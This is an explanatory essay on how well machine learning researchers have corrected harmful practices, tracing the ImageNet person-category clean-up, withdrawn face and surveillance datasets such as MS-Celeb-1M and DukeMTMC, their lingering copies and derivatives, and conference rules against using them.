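# How well has the machine learning community corrected its own harmful practices?

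## What counts as a correction, and how can we tell whether it lasted?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers form a community with its own conferences, customs, and shared code and data. Since about 2018, members of this community have changed practices that they or their critics judged harmful. They have withdrawn datasets, withheld models, asked authors to discuss the harm their work might do, written reporting standards, and refused some kinds of work. No law required most of these changes. AI companies now make voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep, and the researchers' record is one of the closer precedents for judging how well such promises last.

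### The community and its institutions

The researchers work in university groups and company laboratories. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021 and describes company laboratories that behaved much like academic ones. Their staff published heavily and often felt little pressure to work on products. Google had 178 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, more than any university group. Companies also trained an especially high share of the largest models, because few universities could pay for the computing. Shevlane thought companies might stop behaving like academic laboratories once AI became valuable enough. It has since become very valuable, so these figures describe an earlier balance between universities and companies.

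Machine learning papers appear mainly at conferences, which carry the prestige that journals have in other sciences. Three of them cover the whole field: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). CVPR (the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) specialises in images and video. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), for its fortieth annual conference, invites work on subjects from robotics to neuroscience.

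These conferences are very large. NeurIPS received just over 9,400 full submissions in 2020, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) already attributed to rapid growth in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. In 2025 it received 21,575 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) reported that its latest conference had 19,525 valid submissions and used 18,054 reviewers.

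Authors often release their work before reviewers have decided on it. They post a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet checked, usually on the arXiv server. They put their code on GitHub, and reviewers tend to favor papers that link to it. Models and datasets often go to Hugging Face, a company whose site lets anyone download them. Many of the models there are pre-trained, meaning that someone has already trained them on a dataset and others can use or adapt them. By the end of 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026), the site had 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and half a million public datasets.

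### What a conference can refuse, and what nobody can recall

A gatekeeper is a body that can refuse something researchers want. The big conferences are gatekeepers because a paper there brings status and often a job. Shevlane notes that employers advertising research posts ask for publications at these conferences by name.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, a reviewer who suspects a breach of the conference's code of ethics can put an ethics flag on the paper. A separate committee then comments, and the authors may answer. The committee cannot reject papers, but the program chairs, who run that year's selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science. The conference can also revoke a publication after the event.

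Conferences hardly ever reject papers on ethical grounds. At NeurIPS 2021, by Shevlane's count, the chairs rejected one paper for ethical reasons and nearly 7,000 for academic ones. Shevlane argues that rejection is too harsh a tool because the field has no agreed way of weighing risks, and a conference that rejected a large share of its papers on ethical grounds would enrage its attendees. Committees look for milder responses. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 case at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, in which researchers had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the ethical controversy.

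Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2% of submissions, because authors serving as reviewers had broken its rules on the use of language models. Conferences can therefore reject papers in bulk, but chairs seem more willing to do so when the rule is definite and the offence is against the conference itself.

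Even strict conference review comes late in a project. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors submit finished work, whereas a university ethics board or a funder can step in before the work starts. NeurIPS also allows preprints, so a rejected paper may have been circulating for months. Rejection denies the authors prestige but doesn't take the paper offline.

Files are even harder to control. When creators delete a dataset from their own site (a dataset retraction, whether or not they say why), other people's copies survive. So do its derivatives, which are datasets and models that other people made from it, such as a cropped subset or a model trained on the images. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) uses the term "zombie datasets" for withdrawn datasets that keep circulating, sometimes inside other datasets. Users may not hear of the withdrawal.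 The field has no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), and creators often don't give a reason or tell users to stop using the data. For test sets whose developers have abandoned them, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies or industry bodies issue the notices. The problem is worse for models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker later decides.

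### What a correction is

A correction is a change that researchers, conferences or laboratories make to a practice judged harmful, without a law requiring it. This is close to what Prunkl and colleagues call "governance from within", where measures originate and take effect within the scientific community. Somebody has to change what they do, so an apology does not qualify, and a proposed standard qualifies only once people adopt it. The judgement of harm need not be unanimous. Researchers disputed almost every change in the chapters that follow, some because they thought the harm imaginary and others because they thought the remedy useless.

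Researchers themselves can push for a correction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 authors with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, notes that people in the field had begun to take their concerns to employers and governments. Colleagues also criticise each other in public, and NeurIPS set up its ethics review after a few papers from 2019 drew such criticism.

Journalists, artists and others outside the field also expose problems in datasets, as do people who find their own photographs in them. The *Critical Field Guide* credits investigative journalism with uncovering problems in datasets that their creators later withdrew. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) observes that datasets often disappear from public view after critics object to them, and attributes this partly to licences that didn't make clear what users could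 do.

A laboratory that deletes photographs because its lawyers foresee a lawsuit has still made a correction, since no court or statute ordered the deletion. But the correction may last only as long as the legal risk does.

Most cases mix these pressures. The clean-up of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, resulted partly from an artist's exhibit and partly from work that the dataset's creators already had under way. Estimating how much each pressure contributed is often guesswork, especially when the people who made the change gave no reason for it.

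### Four tests

Whether a correction "lasted" can mean several things, and they come apart often enough to need separate tests.

The easiest test is whether the rule still stands, because anyone can read the current rulebook. In 2020 NeurIPS told authors to include a broader impact statement on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. A year later, Beygelzimer and colleagues announced that the conference was dropping the separate section, letting authors put the discussion where they liked, and adding a checklist. The 2026 handbook keeps this looser rule. It also says that authors should no longer use datasets whose creators have taken them down, except to audit or criticise them.

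To tell whether people follow a rule, someone has to count papers, downloads or completed forms. The rule's existence is only weak evidence that they do. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that the ethics statements and codes of research communities typically come with no means of enforcement. People can also keep following a rule out of habit after it lapses.

**Did the harm fall?** Few studies measure this, because the harm usually happens to people outside the research literature. It is also hard to tell what caused a change. Researchers may stop using a dataset of faces because its creators withdrew it or because a bigger one replaced it, and in the second case the people in the pictures are no better off.

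One test of whether a correction lasted is whether people kept to it when that meant losing the best paper of the year, falling behind a competitor, or giving up revenue. A rule is easy to keep when nobody wants what it forbids. Some corrections have never faced this test, and we should record their result as "unknown" rather than as a pass.

The first test, whether the written rule survives, can make a failed correction look successful. Suppose a speech recognition conference learns that a popular dataset contains calls to a crisis line, recorded without the callers' knowledge, and bans papers that use the recordings. Six years later the ban is still in the handbook, unchanged. But most researchers who used the dataset have moved to a "cleaned" version under another name that contains the same calls. Companies train voice products on that version, so the callers are as exposed as before.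 Then a famous laboratory submits the most impressive paper in years, based on the original recordings, and the chairs grant it an exception.

### The main cases, and the ones that left no trace

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Researchers propose datasheets, standard documents on how a dataset came about, what it contains and how others may use it |
| 2018 | Google rules out AI for weapons after staff protest against a military contract |
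| 2018 | The NIPS conference changes its short name to NeurIPS |
| 2019 | Researchers publish the model card, a short standard document on a model's uses, test results and limits |
| 2019 | OpenAI begins the staged release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, putting out small versions first |
| 2019 | Microsoft and Duke University withdraw datasets of faces and pedestrians |
| 2019 | ImageNet's creators announce the removal of offensive labels for people |
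| 2019 | NeurIPS starts a programme to make results easier to reproduce |
| 2020 | NeurIPS requires broader impact statements and begins ethics review |
| 2020 | Researchers at MIT withdraw the Tiny Images dataset |
| 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop or suspend sales of face recognition to US police |
| 2021 | NeurIPS replaces the separate impact statement with a checklist |
| 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
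| 2023 | The German non-profit LAION takes its image dataset LAION-5B offline |
| 2024 | The IEEE Computer Society stops accepting papers that use "Lena", a test image from *Playboy* |
| 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| 2025 | Google drops the weapons pledge from its AI principles |
| 2026 | ICML rejects 497 papers over reviewers' use of language models |

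The cases listed here are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Nearly all involve an American company, university or conference. Many concern pictures of people, which newspapers can print and readers quickly understand, so they get noticed more easily than a flawed dataset of loan records would. This selection could make the field look better or worse than it is. Institutions under public scrutiny may correct themselves more thoroughly than they otherwise would. But researchers who return to a well-known case are often looking for failure, and they have nothing to find when a laboratory quietly shelves a harmful project.

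The same bias affects the evidence about each case. Shevlane emailed large numbers of conference authors to ask for interviews, and the vast majority never replied. Shevlane thought those who did were probably more interested than most in the risks of AI or in questions of publication. Surveys and workshops on research ethics presumably have the same problem, which would tend to make the field look more concerned than it is.

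No survey can include harms that nobody noticed, and there is some reason to think there are many. The ethics review at NeurIPS 2021 relied on technical reviewers to flag papers, and they sometimes missed ones that should have been flagged. One person involved told a workshop that the community could not yet identify all the ethical challenges it faced. Without a full list of harmful practices, nobody can calculate what share the field has corrected, so the cases in the table can only be compared with one another.

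## How were ImageNet's person categories removed, and what did the removal achieve?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 categories. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford announced it in 2009, and for the next decade much of the field used it to train and compare programs that recognise what a picture shows. Most researchers use only 1.4 million of the pictures, in 1,000 categories, which the team chose for a yearly competition. According to Luccioni and Crawford's *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024), the best programs in 2011 failed on about a quarter of the competition's pictures, even with five guesses at each. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet failed on only 16%. This breakthrough, the competition's most famous result, turned the field towards deep learning, the method AlexNet used.

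The full ImageNet collection had 2,832 categories of people, and hundreds of them were insults. The subset used for the ImageNet competition has only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### How insults became labels

The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, with "coffee table" under "table", for example. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which two of ImageNet's creators co-wrote, describes how the team found pictures for WordNet's nouns. They entered the words into several search engines, in several languages. Only about one result in ten was right, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the results.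 Each worker saw a concept, its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed the concept. The team added a picture to the dataset when enough workers agreed on it. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate pictures.

This procedure works well for categories such as Burmese cats. But WordNet also contains slurs, and words that have become unacceptable since the 1980s. In 2009 the team dropped every noun whose WordNet definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but many slurs had no such warning and stayed in.

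Other labels named things that no photograph can show. A debtor looks like anyone else, yet a search for "debtor" returns pictures, and people asked whether a picture shows a certain thing tend to answer yes. Search engines also favor the most distinctive pictures, so the category "Bahamian" filled with people in traditional costumes, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, describes the label "snob" on a picture of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, and "failure, loser" on a picture of a child in sunglasses.

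### Two filters

Yang and colleagues first had twelve graduate students in their department read the 2,832 category names and definitions and mark each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive labels were ones that could hurt if applied wrongly, such as "orphan" or the name of a religion. The students were told to reject a category if they could think of any reason against it, and they rejected 1,593. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, reports that 438 of these were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive.

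Mechanical Turk workers rated the other 1,239 categories from 1 to 5 on how easily each word called up a mental image. The researchers mixed in 20 test words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. They collected about nine ratings per word and set the pass mark at an average of 4. "Cashier" passed with 4.20, while "bookworm" failed with 3.77 and "hobbyist" with 1.20.

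| Group | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Passed both filters | 158 | 133,697 |

The paper proposed deleting only the 1,593 categories and putting a warning on the 1,081, but the team eventually deleted both groups.

When ImageNet (2021) announced the cleaned dataset, it reported removing 2,702 categories, but the table implies 2,674, and the data support the lower number. Luccioni and Crawford count 21,841 categories in the old release and 19,167 in the new one, a difference of 2,674, and the copy on Hugging Face also has 19,167. By Luccioni and Crawford's totals, the new release has 1,043,587 fewer images, which is exactly the number in the two rejected groups combined. ImageNet did not explain the other 28 categories, which look like an error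 in the announcement.

### The tool for rebalancing the pictures

The team also wanted to change who appeared in the remaining pictures. For 139 of the surviving categories, workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age group of the people in 100 pictures from each. On average, only 6.2% of the skin colour labels were "dark", compared with 66.4% in the category "rapper".

Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these records, because a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress the person in the photograph. They designed a web tool instead. A user would choose a category such as "programmer" and a target such as equal numbers of men and women, and the tool would remove pictures of the larger group until the rest met the target. The tool would also withhold a tenth of the smaller group, because users might otherwise work out how the workers had classified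 the missing pictures.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks in the design. It could balance only one trait at a time, because balancing two would leave too few pictures. And without the individual records, nobody could use the data to check whether a model makes more mistakes on people with dark skin. The team seems never to have released the tool. The 2021 announcement doesn't mention it, and the project page links to the paper and a blog post but not to the tool.

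### Did publicity cause the clean-up?

Press reports in September 2019 presented the removal as a response to *ImageNet Roulette*, an artwork by Crawford and Paglen. It was an online program, trained only on ImageNet's person categories, that labeled any photograph a user uploaded. Some labels were funny, but Newcomb (2019) reported in *Fortune* that people with darker skin had received "convict" and "wrongdoer, offender". The program went viral, and Paglen said people used it more than a million times a day, according to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019).

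Crawford and Paglen's exhibition on training data opened in Milan on 12 September. Five days later, Yang and colleagues announced in a post on the ImageNet site that they would remove 600,040 pictures of people. Ruiz drew attention to the timing, and Axios described the announcement as ImageNet's response to the project.

The viral success of *ImageNet Roulette* cannot have started the clean-up. In their post, the team said they had begun the project on 1 September 2018, disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted their paper for peer review in August. They also stressed that they alone had "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work. The start date rests on their own word, but their critics Crawford and Paglen confirmed the January date, writing in their essay of 19 September that the pictures of people had begun to disappear in January, behind a notice about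 site maintenance. The study also included 109,545 judgements by online workers on the people in the pictures, which nobody could have collected and analysed in five days.

The viral app may well have determined when the public heard about the removal. The team had taken most of ImageNet offline and for eight months gave no public reason. For *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, Barber (2019) spoke to Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student who had asked the team for the data that year and received no answer. Dulhanty had assumed there was a technical fault. The team did not answer Barber's questions about why it took the data down. Its paper was still under review, so it could have waited a few more months to announce anything. The most likely reason it didn't is that a million people a day were looking at its labels.

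Critics may also have influenced the team earlier and less visibly. By September 2019, Crawford and Paglen had been studying training datasets for two years, longer than the clean-up project had existed. They thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the five people behind the clean-up, among others, for feedback and conversations "over the years," so ideas could have passed in either direction long before the exhibition opened. The publicity did not bring a quick release. In October 2019 the team promised a first set of updates by the end of that year, but the cleaned dataset went online only in March 2021.

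Some AI experts complained to Axios that the artwork gave a false impression of ImageNet, which researchers used mainly to recognise objects. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating “Excavating AI”*, accused Crawford and Paglen of contradicting themselves about informed consent for the use of people's faces. Lyons was not neutral, having helped to create another dataset that they attack in their essay.

### The thousand categories that most people use

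The clean-up did not change the competition set, the part of ImageNet that nearly everyone downloads, because its three person categories had passed both filters. But many people also appear in that set's pictures of other things, such as chairs and dogs. Birhane and Prabhu audited the set in *Large Image Datasets* and found pornographic pictures, pictures taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach shots, which are arguably worse than offensive labels.

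The team responded in March 2021 by blurring faces. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial face detector over the whole competition set and paid workers to correct its mistakes. They found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the pictures. They then trained standard models on the original pictures, on versions with blurred faces, and on versions with a grey patch over each face. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Models trained on the altered pictures also did about as well as the others when adapted to four further tasks, including classifying features of faces. The researchers warn that blurring doesn't guarantee privacy, because people and programs can sometimes identify a person by height or clothing.

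There was a dispute over credit here too. Birhane and Prabhu had suggested blurring in their own paper and repeatedly tried to contact the ImageNet team. VentureBeat reported in March 2021 that the pair accused the team of erasing the critical work that might have prompted its corrections. Russakovsky promised to add a citation, and the later version of the team's paper includes one.

The creators of the competition set also told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the unblurred version with the blurred one. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found both on the ImageNet site. Removing the person categories had affected researchers very little, because few of them used those categories. Replacing the competition set would have reduced accuracy slightly, and new results would no longer have been strictly comparable with a decade of old ones. The team has not given these drawbacks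 as its reason for keeping the unblurred pictures. Still, this is the closest ImageNet has come to a test of whether people keep to a correction that has drawbacks for them, and the blurred version became only an optional download.

### Objections to the cleaned version

Luccioni and Crawford (the same Crawford who made *ImageNet Roulette*) examined the cleaned dataset and found many remaining problems. The category "model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people photographed asleep on trains and in bed, apparently without knowing it. Nobody pictured had agreed to be in the dataset. The students had rated words rather than pictures, so a category with an inoffensive name could pass whatever its pictures showed. Yang and colleagues had cautioned that "safe" described only the label.

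Many pictures from the deleted categories also stayed in ImageNet, because it often filed the same picture under several labels, and when the team deleted one label, the picture remained under the others. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 such pictures. Some of the changes are harmless, as when a "songstress" becomes a "singer", but pictures from the deleted category "cover girl" are still filed under "G-string".

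They also object to the second filter. Psychologists devised the rating to measure how easily a word evokes a mental image, not whether a photograph can show that the word applies. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing visible separates a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues concede the point in their paper but defend the rating as an established substitute for the measure they wanted.

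Better ratings would not settle the disagreement over whether labelling people in photographs is acceptable at all. Luccioni and Crawford hold that labelling a person's identity from a photograph without that person's consent is wrong in itself, and on that view even 158 categories are too many. The ImageNet team thinks some labelling can be justified, for instance to watch over swimmers at a pool, and wants people to judge each use separately. The swimmer is a fair example because swimming is visible in a photograph, but it is a weaker defence of "friend" and "stranger", which are both among the 158.

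Paglen, by contrast, worried about the deletion itself. He told Barber that old copies would remain on other people's computers, while researchers who wanted to study their biases would have a harder time getting the data.

### Who uses the cleaned version?

The removal is still in effect on ImageNet's official site, where the only full version of the dataset is the cleaned one. The site's *Download* page still offered access to it on request in August 2026.

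Few developers have adopted the cleaned version of ImageNet. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in timm, a large public library of pre-trained vision models, and checked which version of the full ImageNet each was trained on. Only one had used the cleaned version. Most of the models came out before that version or in the same year, but even among the 20 newer ones, only one had used it. Many developers had used the 2011 release, which the official site no longer offers. Others had used private copies at Google and Microsoft that kept the deleted categories.

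More recent download counts also suggest that the original release is still used more than the cleaned one. In March 2026 Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets*, a list of copies tested with timm, showed about 4,930 downloads for a copy of the original release and 189 for the matching copy of the cleaned one. Including two other cleaned variants on the list raises the cleaned total to 692, about a seventh of the original's. These counts are a rough measure, because one automated job can download the same files many times. People who chose the old version could have known about its problems, since the description of Hugging Face's *ImageNet-22k* explains that a newer release has replaced it and that some of the deleted categories were offensive.

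Developers also still use the old data. In February 2025 the timm library added models pre-trained on a subset of the 2011 release, according to a copy of its release notes on Trendshift. The subset keeps the 11,821 categories with the most pictures. These probably include many of the deleted person categories, because some of those held more than 1,500 pictures each.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this harms people. Developers usually retrain a model trained on the full ImageNet on the 1,000 competition categories, after which it can no longer output labels such as "loser". It may still keep some trace of the old labels in how it represents people. Luccioni and Crawford add that they could not tell how many commercial systems had used the data. For the people in the photographs, the gain is that the official site no longer attaches those labels to their pictures, though other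 sites still do.

Even people who have the cleaned version may not know it was cleaned. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted a copy whose uploader described it as the entire ImageNet and added that "for some reason" it had about 19,000 classes instead of 21,000.

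## Did researchers stop using datasets that were withdrawn?

The ImageNet team cleaned its dataset and kept it online, while other creators withdrew theirs entirely. Researchers were still using two of the withdrawn datasets heavily a year later, according to the fullest count so far, which covers only those two.

### Why the creators took them down

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, for training face recognition programs. In 2019 MegaPixels, an investigation of such datasets by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, showed that some of the people Microsoft had labeled celebrities were private individuals, whose pictures the company had copied from the web without asking. The *Financial Times* also reported on the dataset, and Microsoft took it offline without giving a reason on its website. When the newspaper asked for one, the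 company replied that "the research challenge is over".

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) nevertheless treats the removal as a response to ethical concerns. The dataset was removed within days of the second critical report, and creators don't usually delete a dataset just because a competition has ended. The paper dates the removal to April 2019, while *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) gives June.

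DukeMTMC was video of people walking around Duke University's campus. Researchers used it to test programs that follow a person from one camera to the next. MegaPixels also covered this dataset, and Duke then investigated and found that the creators had broken the requirements of the university's ethics board. The creators deleted the data, and one of them apologised in the student newspaper in June 2019. But the dataset's page just stopped working, so a researcher in another country could easily have missed the explanation.

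Harvey and LaPlace also drew attention to Brainwash, a dataset of images from a webcam in a San Francisco café. Stanford had hosted it, and the only reason given on its page for the removal was the depositor's request.

Tiny Images went offline in 2020 with a much clearer notice. Its creators, at MIT and New York University, had collected almost 80 million very small pictures by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, which was also the source of the slurs in ImageNet. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited the dataset and found labels such as "rape suspect" and "child molester". Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The creators published a letter apologising and asking people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. They said the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove all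 the offensive ones.

The critics also objected that people had not consented to the use of their pictures, a problem that better labels could not fix. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which includes a version of their audit, calls this lack of consent the main problem. It suggests replacing those pictures with new ones of people who have agreed and been paid, but warns that only rich institutions could then afford to build datasets.

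### A count of papers from the following year

Peng and colleagues started from a list of 54 datasets of faces and people. They picked MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the two most cited of those that creators had withdrawn, and added Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older face recognition test that was still available. They searched for every paper that cited one of these datasets or a derivative they knew of. Many papers cite a dataset only in passing, so one of them read a sample of 946 papers to see which had used the data. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and about a twentieth for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

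| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,393 | 1,404 |
| Papers in the sample | 275 | 276 |
| Sampled papers that used the data, any year | 114 | 179 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Implied uses in all papers from 2020 | about 370 | about 275 |

The last row scales each sample up to the full set of papers. For DukeMTMC, 73 × 1,393 ÷ 275 is about 370, and for MS-Celeb-1M, 54 × 1,404 ÷ 276 is about 275. If the samples were random, the true figures could easily be 60 higher or lower. Peng and colleagues call all their counts lower bounds because they kept finding papers that used derivatives missing from their list. They also looked only at published research, so they could not count what companies did privately.

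Some of the 2020 papers probably describe projects that began before April 2019. The count also doesn't measure how much researchers would have used the data if it had stayed online. But if each use was a separate paper, nearly two thirds of the DukeMTMC papers in the sample came out in 2020, which would be unlikely if the retraction had worked.

### Copies, cropped pictures and finished models

Deleting the original files did little because so many other versions existed. Peng and colleagues could still get MS-Celeb-1M itself from two public archives, Academic Torrents and Archive.org. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) found that someone had uploaded it to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

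The original DukeMTMC videos disappeared, as far as Peng and colleagues could tell, but most researchers had never needed them. They used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of still pictures that other researchers had cropped from the videos to test re-identification, which means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. The pictures could be cropped automatically using the original annotations, and the derivative became much more popular than the original dataset. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, had earlier counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of which used derivatives.

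The most convenient derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M were pre-trained models. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released models trained on the dataset, and 20 were still available after the retraction. Someone who downloads such a model can build a face recognition product without obtaining any of the photographs.

Derivatives can also cause harm that the original dataset did not. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets they studied, counting each type of pre-trained model as one. They judged that 21 made new and ethically doubtful applications possible, such as recognising people who wear masks. Seven added labels, including gender, race and whether a face was "attractive".

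People mostly ignored the licences that might have limited this use. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives. Only 3 of the 21 repositories kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. When Microsoft took down the website, it also removed the licence, so people who found a copy of the dataset elsewhere could no longer look up the terms.

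Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions about whether companies may use models trained on non-commercial data. One participant said nearly everybody assumed that data licences did not cover models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A company that trained a product on such a dataset would fairly clearly break the licence, but it can get much the same result by downloading a model already trained on that data. The researchers describe the evidence from these discussions as tentative and anecdotal.

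The creators' silence probably made things worse. In 2019, the year MS-Celeb-1M was removed, a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of it as training data for a competition at ICCV, a major computer vision conference. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* also used that version, although it studied how such data collection affects the people pictured. Its researchers knew about the removal but said they needed to test a realistic model.

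CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the field's most common tests, are small subsets of Tiny Images with new labels. Luccioni and colleagues complain that nobody systematically reviewed them after Tiny Images was withdrawn. The new labels are mostly harmless, such as "frog" and "truck", so the creators' stated reason for the withdrawal hardly applies. The critics' objection about consent still applies to any recognisable person in the pictures, though there can't be many at 32 by 32 pixels.

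### What happened when a conference checked

Researchers who wanted to publish on re-identification in 2020 had a practical reason to use DukeMTMC, because earlier papers had reported their scores on it. A new method looked weak without a comparison to those scores, and reviewers could request one. Few reviewers asked where the data had come from.

NeurIPS began its ethics review in 2020, the year it considered *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID*, which used DukeMTMC. According to the published review notes, three of the four reviewers had scored the paper as acceptable or nearly so before one reviewer pointed out that the dataset had been offline for a year. The conference sent the paper to its ethics panel, which recommended that no accepted NeurIPS paper use the dataset. One ethics reviewer wrote that Duke's students had little power to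 object to surveillance by their own university. After reading the panel's comments, the reviewers who had favored the paper lowered their scores to just below acceptance.

The area chair, who makes the recommendation on a paper, thought it unfair to reject this paper for its data alone. DukeMTMC's removal was fairly recent, and the authors had pointed out that papers at CVPR that year also used it. So NeurIPS accepted the paper on the condition that the authors remove every DukeMTMC result, tell readers that nobody should use the dataset any more, and show their findings on other data. The program chairs checked the final version before confirming the acceptance. They put the same conditions on a second paper, *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020).

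This worked, and the authors gave up little, since the final version of the first paper reports large gains on two other datasets, Market-1501 and MSMT17. It is less clear whether the change helped the people on camera. Like the dataset it replaced, Market-1501 contains pictures of people on a university campus, taken by cameras outside a supermarket at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Other conferences followed with general rules. CVPR added an entry on withdrawn datasets to its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) in November 2021. In *About Datasets*, a set of answers for conference authors, Kellenberger says papers generally should not use withdrawn datasets, and names DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M as examples. Authors who see no other way to make a fair comparison can still use one if they explain why in detail, but reviewers may not demand a comparison on withdrawn data. This last rule probably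 matters most, since it removes the main professional penalty for leaving DukeMTMC out.

The handbook's rule against using datasets that their creators have taken down comes from the code of ethics that NeurIPS (2023) announced in April 2023.

Nobody seems to have measured how well authors obey these rules, or repeated the count by Peng and colleagues. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found only four GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, and contrasted this with the earlier figure of 21. But the two studies searched differently, so the drop may not be real.

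More recent papers suggest that use of these datasets has declined less than the rules would imply. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) compares methods on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC because the works it covers used those two the most. It mentions in a single sentence that Duke retracted the dataset and that some researchers still use it. Some of the works reviewed may predate the retraction, but a student who learned the subject from this review would find DukeMTMC among the standard tests six years after its removal. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable from its original source but warns that people frequently share such datasets online.

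### A procedure for withdrawing data

Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had fully or partly withdrawn, and found that only the Tiny Images team had told users to stop using the data. They proposed a standard procedure for withdrawing datasets, which they call deprecation. Creators would publish a report with their reasons, a plan for cutting off access and dealing with derivatives, a timetable, and a way for users to appeal. They would also specify in the report who may still see the data, for instance to study its effects. Conferences would make authors confirm that they had not used deprecated datasets, and could reject papers that used them.

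Their worked example is a fictional dataset of six million faces called FaceFeels. The laboratory emails everyone who applied to download the data, asks other sites to remove their copies, and takes its own copy offline after 30 days. Users can appeal during those 30 days, and the laboratory responds within 15 days. It keeps one copy for approved auditors, which would address Crawford and Paglen's concern that researchers can't study the faults of a deleted dataset.

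To help people find the report, the plan would also give each dataset a permanent identifier, like the ones journals give to articles, and have a body such as NeurIPS keep a public register of withdrawals. At the time, only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a permanent identifier.

NeurIPS adopted some of the proposed measures for withdrawn datasets. In its code of ethics, it tells authors to check with creators that a dataset is still available for use and refers to its list of deprecated datasets, but it does not ask creators for a report, a timetable or an appeals process.

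Hosting sites have done less. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* notes that Hugging Face and Kaggle, another large data-sharing site, can issue permanent identifiers. It also shows the warning that Papers with Code, a catalogue of research and datasets, put on its Tiny Images page. Luccioni and colleagues wanted this kind of notice, but Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in 2025.

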